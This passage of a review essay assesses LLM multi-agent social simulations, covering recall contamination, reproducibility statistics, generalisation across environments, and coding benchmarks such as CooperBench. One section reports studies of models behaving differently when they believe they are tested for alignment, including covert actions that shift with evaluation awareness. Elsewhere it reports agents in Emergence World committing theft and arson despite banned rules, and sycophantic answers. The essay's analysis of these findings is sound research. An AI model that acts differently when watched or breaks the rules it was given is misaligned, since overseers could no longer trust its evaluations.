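A critic could fairly say that the reply is convincing on these extra results but less so on the basic one, that the agents converge on a convention. The instructions reward matching, and much simpler programs also reach a convention when they play this game, so convergence alone shows very little about language models, whether or not they recognise the game. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that recognition can be a serious problem elsewhere. When they informally asked models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most said they had based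 their choices on published research.

Prior knowledge can skew experiments with people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to play coordination games as theory predicts. This makes the students a poor sample of the public, but they are still really playing the games.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

The students' case shows the difference between two uses of these experiments. Some researchers want to use agents in place of thousands of human participants to study a rumour or a policy. Others want to know how AI agents themselves behave. The PIMMUR audit is mainly about claims of human likeness, and it exempts studies that only test whether a group of machines does something.

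Recognising a published experiment does the most harm when agents are used to predict how people will behave. An agent that remembers how people behaved in the experiment will match them very well, but this doesn't show that it can predict what people would do in a situation nobody has studied.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for using agents to simulate people. It cites a test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predictions of the treatment effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to an agent. The agents predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own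 answers from two weeks earlier did. Three of the studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed tested models on data that could not have been in their training text, to rule out recall.

In Hewitt and colleagues' test, GPT-4 forecast how people would respond instead of pretending to be one of them, an approach Anthis and colleagues recommend. A forecaster should be familiar with the literature, so recognising a study is a problem only if the model has already seen the result it is asked to forecast.

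However, these successes mostly concern people answering questions alone, and provide little evidence about groups in which people react to each other. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in repeated social dilemmas on a network, and found that agents can match people as a group without matching them as individuals. For example, a simulated town might cooperate as much as a real one even if its simulated residents don't behave like the real ones.

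Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that models vary too little, misrepresent some groups and favour answers that please the user, and that they may reach human-like answers in very unhuman ways. In one game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the models that Gao and colleagues tested nearly always chose 19 or 20. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this sameness the "average persona" problem. The problem would be especially damaging in a study of coalitions or rank, where differences between members may decide who leads.

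A model that can infer what the researcher hopes to find may also supply that result, because it was trained to give people what they want. Better models could make this problem worse. Anthis and colleagues therefore defend only modest uses for now, such as trying out a questionnaire before giving it to people, or looking for ideas worth testing. Mistakes in these uses do little harm because a study with people follows.

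Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, doubt that most simulations of interacting agents justify more than that. Agents in older simulations followed a few simple rules, which made them unrealistic but easy to inspect. Language models make agents more lifelike, but also make it harder to see why they act as they do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), the preprint of the review, sorted 35 papers by how the researchers had checked their results. Fourteen relied mainly on resemblance to a well-known social pattern, 12 on a person's or another model's judgement that the behaviour looked right, and 12 on human data. Some used more than one of these.

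Resemblance to a well-known pattern is weak evidence that the behaviour is the agents' own, because well-known patterns are the easiest for a model to recall from its training data. Even a good match with human data doesn't establish the cause, as the two versions of the friendship network show.

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require more checks. A simulation used only to suggest an idea should at least give the same result with another prompt and another model. A claim about why something happens needs tests that vary the agents' memory, how they interact and how researchers measure the outcome. Policy advice needs the most checks, because a government may act on it. By this standard, the original fake news study could have suggested that confirmation bias helps false stories spread, but it could not have shown that agents have that bias, because its instructions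 supplied it.

### Agents that know they are being tested

Knowing game theory is not a problem in an agent that will negotiate for a company, because it will have the same knowledge when it does that job. For claims about AI agents themselves, the important question is whether they would act differently if they did not think they were being tested.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much such a belief might matter. Twenty current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, each played a national leader deciding whether to start a war. They rated their willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military victims, and the economic cost. In half the trials, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

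Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. The smallest drop was 5.4 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but with the sentence present, civilian victims were the most important for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian lives.

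However, the sentence both announces a test and mentions human values, so it could have worked as an instruction to be humane. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding a sentence that mentions human values but not a test would help separate them. The models also gave single ratings and did not deal with other agents.

More direct experiments change a model's awareness of being tested without telling it anything. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who raised or lowered this awareness by adjusting models' internal activity. This changed the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added thoughts about being evaluated to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how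 often the model acted covertly.

The problem has already affected how developers test their models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 Anthropic report, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without remarking on it.

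None of these experiments involved coalitions or bargaining, where the effect could go either way. Agents that suspect a test of their character may be more agreeable than usual, which might explain some of the unprofitable generosity that O'Neill and colleagues saw in their conquest game. But agents that know they are only playing a game may also lie more freely, because a broken promise in Diplomacy hurts nobody. In the COMPACT games, changing the story from cowboys to pirates made less difference than changing the model, but both stories are obviously make-believe. A more useful comparison would present the same payoffs once as a board game and once as a routine job, such as dividing delivery routes among several firms, and count how many promises the agents kept in each.

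## Would the same society turn out the same way twice?

Behaviour that comes from neither the instructions nor the training text may still be due to chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a simulated society can develop differently each time, even with the same agents, rules and starting conditions. An early quarrel may determine who talks to whom for the rest of the run. Researchers can only find out whether a result would recur by running the simulation again.

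### One run, one observation

If a pollster questions a thousand strangers separately, each answer is new evidence. But agents in a simulated society read and respond to one another, so if one of them persuades the rest to follow a leader, that counts as one event, however many agents follow.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much evidence this costs. Let $\rho$ measure how alike the agents within a run are, from 0 (no more alike than agents from different runs) to 1 (identical). A run of $m$ agents then tells a researcher as much about the average agent as

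$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents would. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten, and a million are still worth about ten. A single run can't reveal $\rho$, because there is no other run to compare it with. And for anything that a society has only one of, such as a leader or a shared convention, a run is one observation whatever its size.

Suppose a hierarchy forms in all $n$ runs of a society. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this is $p^n$. The lowest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

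$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all showing the pattern | Lowest compatible true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single run can show that a pattern is possible, which is useful to know if nobody expected it. But the pattern might be absent from 19 of the next 20 runs.

Interaction can also turn a small difference into a large one. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each condition 30 times and treated the run as the unit of analysis. A change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by about 75 percentage points when two copies of the model played each other, but by only 27 points on average when it played against four fixed strategies. Two other models were also more sensitive when they played copies of themselves, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive.

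Readers often can't tell how many runs a result is based on. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the number of runs in 37% of those they scored on this point. Only one person did the scoring, so the figure is approximate.

### Three kinds of repetition

A society run twice can turn out the same in three ways. Its statistics can repeat, such as the number of alliances or the steepness of the hierarchy. Its relationships can repeat, so that the same two agents become allies each time. Or the same individuals can end up on top. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, the populations in Chicken Coop nearly always formed a perfect pecking order, but which agent came out on top was arbitrary.

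Downes and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt the experiment on shared conventions, using 24 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that chose between the letters M and Q. In 20 runs of their basic version, the population settled on M seven times and on Q 13 times, a split that could arise by chance if both letters were equally likely to win. Agreement took about 16 rounds on average. Someone who watched only one run would have been right that a convention forms, but could easily have been wrong about which letter usually wins, if either does.

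In the basic version, the model predicted, as an outside observer, what a player would choose. When Downes and colleagues told the model that it was the player, all 20 populations settled on M in about five rounds. Whether the same option wins each time can therefore depend on a prompt detail that a short description of the experiment might leave out.

Researchers can also measure whether the same individuals succeed each time. For each song in their markets, Hashemi and colleagues calculated the difference in its share of recommendations between each pair of the eight parallel worlds, then averaged the differences. The average would be zero if each song had the same share in every world. The same calculation would work for agents, using each agent's share of wins or votes.

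Some reports of hierarchy can't yet show whether the same hierarchy would form again. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes a "proto-hierarchy" in sessions of nine to 25 agents that lasted about an hour. It acknowledges that only larger, longer and repeated sessions could show whether the same agents tend to lead.

### Ten runs from the same start

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same society ten times, for about 700 hours in total. It had 50 agents, each with a fixed persona (a description of an invented person) and a memory it wrote itself. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or talk in group workspaces. They had no task, role or shared goal. An agent woke when it received a notification or after 30 minutes without activity, and could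 then read, reply, post, add to its memory or do nothing.

All ten runs began with the same personas and empty memories. They also used the same fixed copy of a model, Qwen3.5-122B, because companies can update the models they offer online without notice. The runs could diverge only through randomness in the model's output and the resulting differences in timing.

Questioning the agents might have changed their behaviour, since an agent asked about its friends may remember the question. So the researchers copied every agent at scheduled points and gave the questionnaires to the copies while the originals carried on.

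In the first hours, almost every agent was in contact with others. In all ten runs, contact then narrowed to a small set of lasting pairs. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Reading the other's public post was enough to count as contact. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became lasting. From one hour to the next, 57% of the pairs that had been in contact for less than seven hours lost contact, and only 1.4% of the pairs out of contact resumed it. Lasting pairs stayed in contact 81% of the time.

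The society's statistics were similar from run to run. Of 37 measures, 32 met the researchers' standard for stability, a standard deviation across runs of less than 0.71 times the average. This is lenient, because a measure that averaged 100 would pass with a standard deviation of 70. But most measures varied much less. Among the 31 the researchers plotted, the median standard deviation was 17% of the average, and none exceeded 50%.

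The standard may also be unfair to the five measures that failed, all of which averaged close to zero. One was the tendency to pair up with agents from the same region. If agents reliably have no such tendency, even tiny differences between runs will be large compared with the average.

### Did the same pairs form again?

With 81 lasting pairs in each run, some would recur by luck. Alisch and colleagues compared the number that did with two null models.

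The simpler one treats every pair as equally likely to last, with a 6.6% chance in each run. It doesn't account for some agents being more sociable than others. Even if agents choose partners at random, two that each keep ten lasting partners will end up together far more often than two that each keep one, so their pairing would recur only because both are sociable.

The stricter null model removes this explanation. It keeps each agent's number of lasting partners in each run but shuffles who those partners were. If A was paired with B, and C with D, the program might pair A with D and C with B instead. The program repeats this shuffle many times in every run, then counts how many pairs recur.

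| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected from each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| 2 runs | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 runs | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 runs | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 runs | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more runs, compared with 3.5 expected under the simpler model. Accounting for sociability raises the expected number to 12.2, which explains nearly half of the excess, but none of the 400 shuffles produced as many as 23. Some pairs therefore seem to have formed because those two agents suited each other.

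The effect is small, though. Judging by the counts, two agents that formed a lasting pair in one run had about an 11% chance of doing so in any other. That chance would be 7% if all pairs were equally likely and 9% if it depended only on how sociable each agent was. In an average run, 37 of the 81 lasting pairs formed in none of the other nine runs. A researcher with only one run could have described the network accurately, but most of the friendships they predicted for another run would have been wrong.

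The gap between the null models also shows that the same agents tended to be sociable in each run. If different agents had been sociable each time, preserving each agent's number of partners would not have raised the expected number of repeats. This is some evidence that individuals keep their positions, but an agent with many contacts does not necessarily have high rank, and these agents had nothing to compete for.

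Memory may be one reason so few friendships recurred. In a separate test, Alisch and colleagues exchanged memories or personas between an agent with an authoritarian persona and 20 others. Exchanging either one moved the recipient's questionnaire answers about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Agents with the same persona can therefore answer differently if their histories differ. All 20 exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent, so the figure might not hold for other personas.

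### Other models and other personas

Alisch and colleagues then changed the model or the source of the personas. Nemotron, PersonaHub, Anthology and Twin-2K-500 are collections of personas, and Twin-2K-500 is based on survey answers from real people.

| Model and personas | Runs | Lasting partners per agent | Share of lasting contact with the main partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Nemotron (main version) | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
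| Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, PersonaHub | 5 | about 5 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Anthology | 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Nemotron | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Nemotron | 1 | 39 | 5% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents had lasting contact with 39 of the 49 others, so contact hardly narrowed. This was a single run, but it differed from the main version by far more than the ten main runs differed from one another, so the difference probably comes from the model.

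The main version was the only one in which pairs recurred more often than the stricter null model predicts. The results for the other personas are inconclusive because five runs are too few. When the researchers picked five of the ten main runs at random, they usually couldn't detect the effect either.

The test with Llama 4 Scout was stronger, because it had ten runs and its agents also formed a few close pairs. No pair lasted in four or more runs. The stricter null model predicts 1.9 such pairs. An effect as large as the one in the main version would have produced about 3.7, with only about a 2% chance of seeing none. The recurring friendships are therefore a finding about one model with one set of personas.

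Llama 4 Scout also produced a result that disappeared over repeated runs. In the main version, pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were 1.29 times as likely as others to become lasting pairs in any given hour, while similar personalities made little difference. The first run with Llama 4 Scout gave an even higher figure, 1.39. Over ten runs, including that one, the average was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If the researchers had stopped after one run, they would have reported that the finding held for a second model.

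Alisch and colleagues caution that the narrowing may be typical of societies without goals. An agent that needs others to finish a job has a reason to keep talking to them.

### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI released its simulated town in May 2026, and the results reached the public as a ranking of models. The headline of a *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), called Claude "the safest" and reported that Grok's agents had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days.

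*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the makers' own paper, describes five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents had jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator, voted on proposals, and died if they ran out of energy. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, but the agents were able to commit all three. The crime figures come from Emergence AI's company announcement, also titled *Emergence World*.

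| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |

These figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each version "several times" and chose a representative run. The exact numbers varied, but each town's general character stayed the same. They don't say how many runs they did, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

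How reassuring this is depends on how many runs "several" means. If it means three, a town that survived every time might still have a true survival rate of only 37%. Comparisons between towns are more reliable. If Claude's town survived all three runs and Grok's collapsed in all three, a split this clean in Claude's favor would happen by luck only one time in 20. So the broad contrast between those towns is probably real, if the general outcomes were as consistent as the makers report. The crime counts are less certain, and a list of survivors and crimes for every run would show how much they varied.

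Even the number of crimes in a single town is unclear. The announcement gives 352 for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The two figures may come from different runs or cover different acts.

The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, according to the paper, and one agent committed all three. According to the announcement, Claude's agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" there. The three violations are very weak evidence that Claude learns bad behaviour from its neighbours, because one agent's acts in one run are not independent of one another.

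The paper also reports a much larger change in the opposite direction. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues take as a sign that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. However, Grok's own town lasted only about four days, so the two rates may come from different stages in a town's life.

Inequality was highest in the mixed town, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, compared with 0.48 in Claude's town. But the makers calculated the coefficient only among survivors, so the mixed town's figure is based on the savings of three agents at the end of one run.

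Agents running the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third, Anchor, committed three. The three agents had different jobs and histories with their neighbours. Running the mixed town repeatedly, with the models rotated through the ten jobs, would show whether Flora's record came from the model, the job or the events of that run.

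## Does a result in one social environment carry over to another?

Running a simulation again shows whether a result holds in the same setting. Claims about social skill usually cover settings that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm picks the model that won a bargaining game and has it buy parts from suppliers. Much will be different:

- The partners may run on other models and have instructions to bargain hard.
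- The rules may be looser. The game enforced every agreement, but a supplier can deliver late.
- The stakes are money, where the game had only points.
- The group may be larger, with dozens of suppliers who also sell to competitors.
- The interaction may last for years, so a reputation for trickery costs more than it did in ten rounds.
- The agent has tools, such as email and a payment system, and can make new kinds of mistakes with them.
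- People may read the agent's messages and reply, and some will try to fool it.

Any of these changes could alter which agent ranks first. The game result is a good guide only if the changes have little effect or the researchers varied the same things in their test.

### Why the score depends on the partners

In a social task, each agent's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so changing the partners changes the task. Suppose two agents each play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of many partners. Each player scores 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. The first agent, a reciprocator, cooperates in round one and then copies its partner's last move. The second always betrays.

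| Total over ten rounds | Partner always cooperates | Partner is also a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 30 | 30 |
| Betrayer | 50 | 14 |

The betrayer comes first, with an average of 32 to 30, if half the partners always cooperate, but second, with 26 to 30, if only a third do. Both rankings are correct, and playing more rounds with the same partners would only make each more certain. An agent's social score therefore depends on its partners, and the changes of rank between the COMPACT games show that it also depends on the rules.

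### Melting Pot

Researchers at DeepMind built the first large test around this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases.

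Melting Pot has 21 games for two to 16 players. The agents had no language and learned by trial and error from images of the game. They could practise each game with one another for as long as the researchers liked, but were then tested with strangers that the researchers had trained separately and kept hidden. Each combination of a game and a set of strangers is called a scenario, and there were about 85. In "resident" scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in. In another kind, every player is a copy of the same agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

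Agents often did well with familiar partners and badly with strangers. In a game that rewards joint hunting, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well during training as agents trained to maximise their own. The group-trained agents did worse in tests with strangers, who could exploit them because they had only met cooperators. But in a game where players must share the work of cleaning a river, only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do much better than chance.

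*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) states that the method is limited because it assumes the agents already know the game. A good score is evidence that an agent can cope with new partners under familiar rules.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which reports on a contest held at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The contest had five settings and used Concordia, a text simulation in which a game master describes the situation to each player and decides what their actions lead to.

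| Setting | What the players face |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk before each one |
| Pub Coordination | Friends who prefer different pubs but want to end up together, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Merchants who agree prices over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers who gain if enough of them strike, though each earns more by working |
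| State Formation | Two villages that need an alliance against raiders, with elders who must also satisfy their own villagers |

Twenty-five teams entered. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, and the teams wrote only the program around it, such as the memory and planning steps. Differences between entries therefore came from the programs, not from the teams' budgets.

The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, with different places, times, numbers of players and partners. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agents were in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. In most scenarios, an agent could do well only by finding deals that also benefited others, but the organisers included a few uncooperative groups to see whether agents would adapt.

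The organisers rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in each scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. In one scenario the agents averaged almost 0.9, but in most they averaged less than 0.5. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo and checked the ranking with three voting methods, which all put the same three entries on top. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' own baseline, a "rational agent".

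Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings whose labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was also the main skill that separated the best entries from the baseline, while the worst entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

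However, five settings are too few to establish which skill agents struggled with. Every setting except Haggling had the persuasion label, so the estimated negative effect of persuasion could come from anything that makes Haggling easier than the other four. Only the pub setting had the coordination label, so agents may have found coordination hard or just been confused by the closures.

A low score in the final test isn't enough to show that skill failed to carry over, because the agents might have scored just as poorly in development. But several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting may explain the results better than any limit on what language models can do. A table of both scores for every entry would show how far each one fell. The model may also have lowered the scores, since it sometimes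 produced text unrelated to the task.

The contest also tested agents on a fairly small change of environment. An agent that had haggled in one town had to haggle in another with different merchants. All five settings appeared in both phases, so the contest did not test whether skill at haggling would help an agent organise a strike.

### How many environments are enough?

Lee Cronbach, who had dismissed the early work on social intelligence as fruitless, later led the development of a method for answering this question. Generalisability theory divides the differences in scores according to where they come from. Let $\sigma^2_a$ be the variance between agents in their average skill across all the environments of interest. Let $\sigma^2_{ae}$ be the variance that arises because some agents suit some environments better than others, and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ the noise from run to run. If every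 agent plays $n_r$ runs in each of the same $n_e$ environments, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ae}}{n_e} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_e n_r}}$$

The result is the share of variance in the agents' average scores that reflects general skill. Differences in difficulty between environments don't affect this share, because every agent faces the same environments.

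Take an invented case in which the three variances are 1, 2 and 3, and a researcher can afford 100 runs per agent.

| How the 100 runs are spread | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs in one environment | 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.03) | 0.33 |
| 10 runs in each of ten environments | 1 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.03) | 0.81 |
| 1 run in each of 100 environments | 1 / (1 + 0.02 + 0.03) | 0.95 |

With a single environment, even a million runs per agent would leave the reliability at a third. The researcher couldn't detect this from the scores, because one game gives no way to separate an agent's general skill from its skill at that game. Reliability calculated from the consistency of scores within the game would be (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 0.03), or 0.99.

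Partners need to vary too. If half of the 2 comes from the rules and half from the partners, and the researcher uses ten environments with the same partners in all of them, the partners' half doesn't shrink. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.03), or 0.47, compared with 0.81 if each environment had new partners.

The formula assumes that the environments tested are a fair sample of those the claim covers. Ten versions of a shared fishery might reliably measure restraint in fisheries but would provide little evidence about bargaining. In practice, researchers choose environments that are easy to build and score, so the real reliability for a broad claim is probably lower than the formula gives.

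### Coding alone and coding in pairs

Some of the best evidence on whether skill carries over comes from ordinary programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents that can write code alone can also do it with a partner. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features that affect overlapping parts of a real open-source program. In the solo version, one agent writes both features. In the paired version, each agent writes one in its own copy of the program, and the two can message each other but can't see each other's work. A script then merges the copies and runs the tests for both features.

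| Model | Solved alone | Solved in pairs | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The paper's abstract reports that agents succeeded 30% less often in pairs on average. The counts behind this table imply a larger drop of 46% across the five models, and an appendix that adjusts for task difficulty gives 41%.

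The pairs succeeded about as often when the researchers stopped them from messaging each other. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but the agents tended to discuss where to make changes and neglect what the changes should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages and over 3,000 words about line numbers. One meant a new option to be off by default, the other reported it as on, and neither noticed the mismatch. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

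Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence. In the version they presented in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for the agents, so splitting a job between two isolated workers doesn't make the tasks impossible. Some of the gap between people and agents probably comes from coding ability, since the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks even alone. But when working in pairs, the best models still failed about half of the tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone.

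On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added one more feature, some decline was inevitable, because more features had to work. But if each feature had kept the same chance of success as in the pairs, the rates would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The larger drop suggests that coordination itself became harder.

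### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have narrowed the gap in some tests. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 55.5% of the same 652 tasks alone and 50.5% in pairs, a relative loss of only 9%. A team with a lead agent solved 61.8%. However, the GPT-5.5 pairs shared a version-control system, a tool for exchanging and combining code changes, so the improvement over GPT-5 may come from the tool as much as from the model. With the original paired set-up and Claude Opus 4.6, the loss was as large as before, with one agent solving 26 of 47 tasks and pairs solving 13.

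Du and colleagues also judged that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks had tests that required something the instructions left unclear or never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. When they removed those tasks, success rates rose, but the team still did best, followed by the single agent and then the pairs.

Other benchmarks give conflicting results on which models suffer most from working together. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which compared eleven models, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo success and the strongest lost least. In *TeamBench* (2026), where each agent has a fixed role, several models with low solo scores did better in a team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.2. Some of this pattern could be chance, since a model that was unlucky in the solo test will tend to improve in any second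 test. Even so, nobody could have predicted the *TeamBench* result from *The Collaboration Tax*.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows the problem within a single study. It tested five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in four settings where several users want a share of something scarce. Each setting was run with a single coordinator acting for all the users and with a team in which each user had their own agent. Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. Part of this gap may not reflect a lack of skill, because the coordinator knows what everyone wants and has no reason to favour anyone, whereas each agent in a team works for its own user.

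The effect of messages depended on the setting. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result without messages and 30% with them, compared with 64% for the coordinator. But messages made Opus 5 teams worse in a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients. In the cases where each patient gave all the facts, in one call or over several, the teams could also read shared patient notes. They succeeded in 81.0% of these cases without messages and 69.5% with them. A researcher who had studied only the budget would therefore have recommended a message channel for the clinic too, where it did harm.

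The remedies differed as well. A lead agent helped teams share the budget. In the clinic, instructions such as "book before ending the call" raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports the CooperBench researchers' view that better prompting won't solve the problem and that models need training in collaboration. The clinic result counts against this view, although the instructions were specific to running a clinic and would not help a pair of programmers.

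Dividing information among agents still greatly reduces their performance. In *Sanzaru* (2026), agents defuse simulated bombs. GPT-5.6 Luna defused 90% of them when one agent had all the views, the manual and the cutters, but only 41% when three agents had to share what they knew.

Newer models seem to cope better with larger groups, at least in one test. *CoCoBench* (2026), which has agents plan physical tasks together, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 held up fairly well as teams grew from two to four, while one weak model's success rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. It also found that agents good at one kind of coordination could be poor at another.

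### Two million agents on Moltbook

All these groups had been given a task. In *Superminds Test*, published in April 2026, Li, Li and colleagues studied what a large population does without one. They used Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which by then hosted over two million of them. They called a group collectively intelligent if, without an assigned structure, it achieved more than its best member could alone. To test this, they put "probing agents" on the live platform. These agents looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers.

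The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limit of expert knowledge. Nobody commented on 98.4% of them. Only 0.19% received a correct answer, compared with 7.0% for GPT-5.2 and 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers asked each model directly. Of the 35 questions that received comments, agents on the platform answered four correctly, while GPT-5.2 alone answered five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered seven. Thirty-five questions are too few to show whether discussion made the agents better or worse.

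The second test used school arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread over comments by different agents. Other members did not reply to 93 of the 103 posts. The remaining 10 posts drew 12 attempted answers, 11 of them correct, so agents could combine the facts when they tried. In the last test, members only had to continue a count, for example by adding two to the previous number. Thirty-five of the 50 posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 replies to the other 15 continued the count correctly.

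Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't produce collective intelligence, and the results support this for Moltbook at the time of the study. But they mostly measured a lack of replies. An agent that didn't reply may have ignored the question or never seen it, and it had no reason to answer either way. People on a social network would probably ignore a stranger's counting game too, so a human comparison would help. The findings are weak evidence about what the same agents could do if someone asked them to work together.

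The silence is harder to interpret because human owners may decide some of what the members post, although Li and colleagues treat the members as autonomous. Owners who wrote clever replies themselves would make the population look more intelligent than it was. Owners who used their agents to advertise would make it look less intelligent, and might account for some of the spam. An owner who pays for every word an agent reads may also let it visit only rarely. To separate these causes, researchers would have to run a similar network themselves, with agents whose instructions they know.

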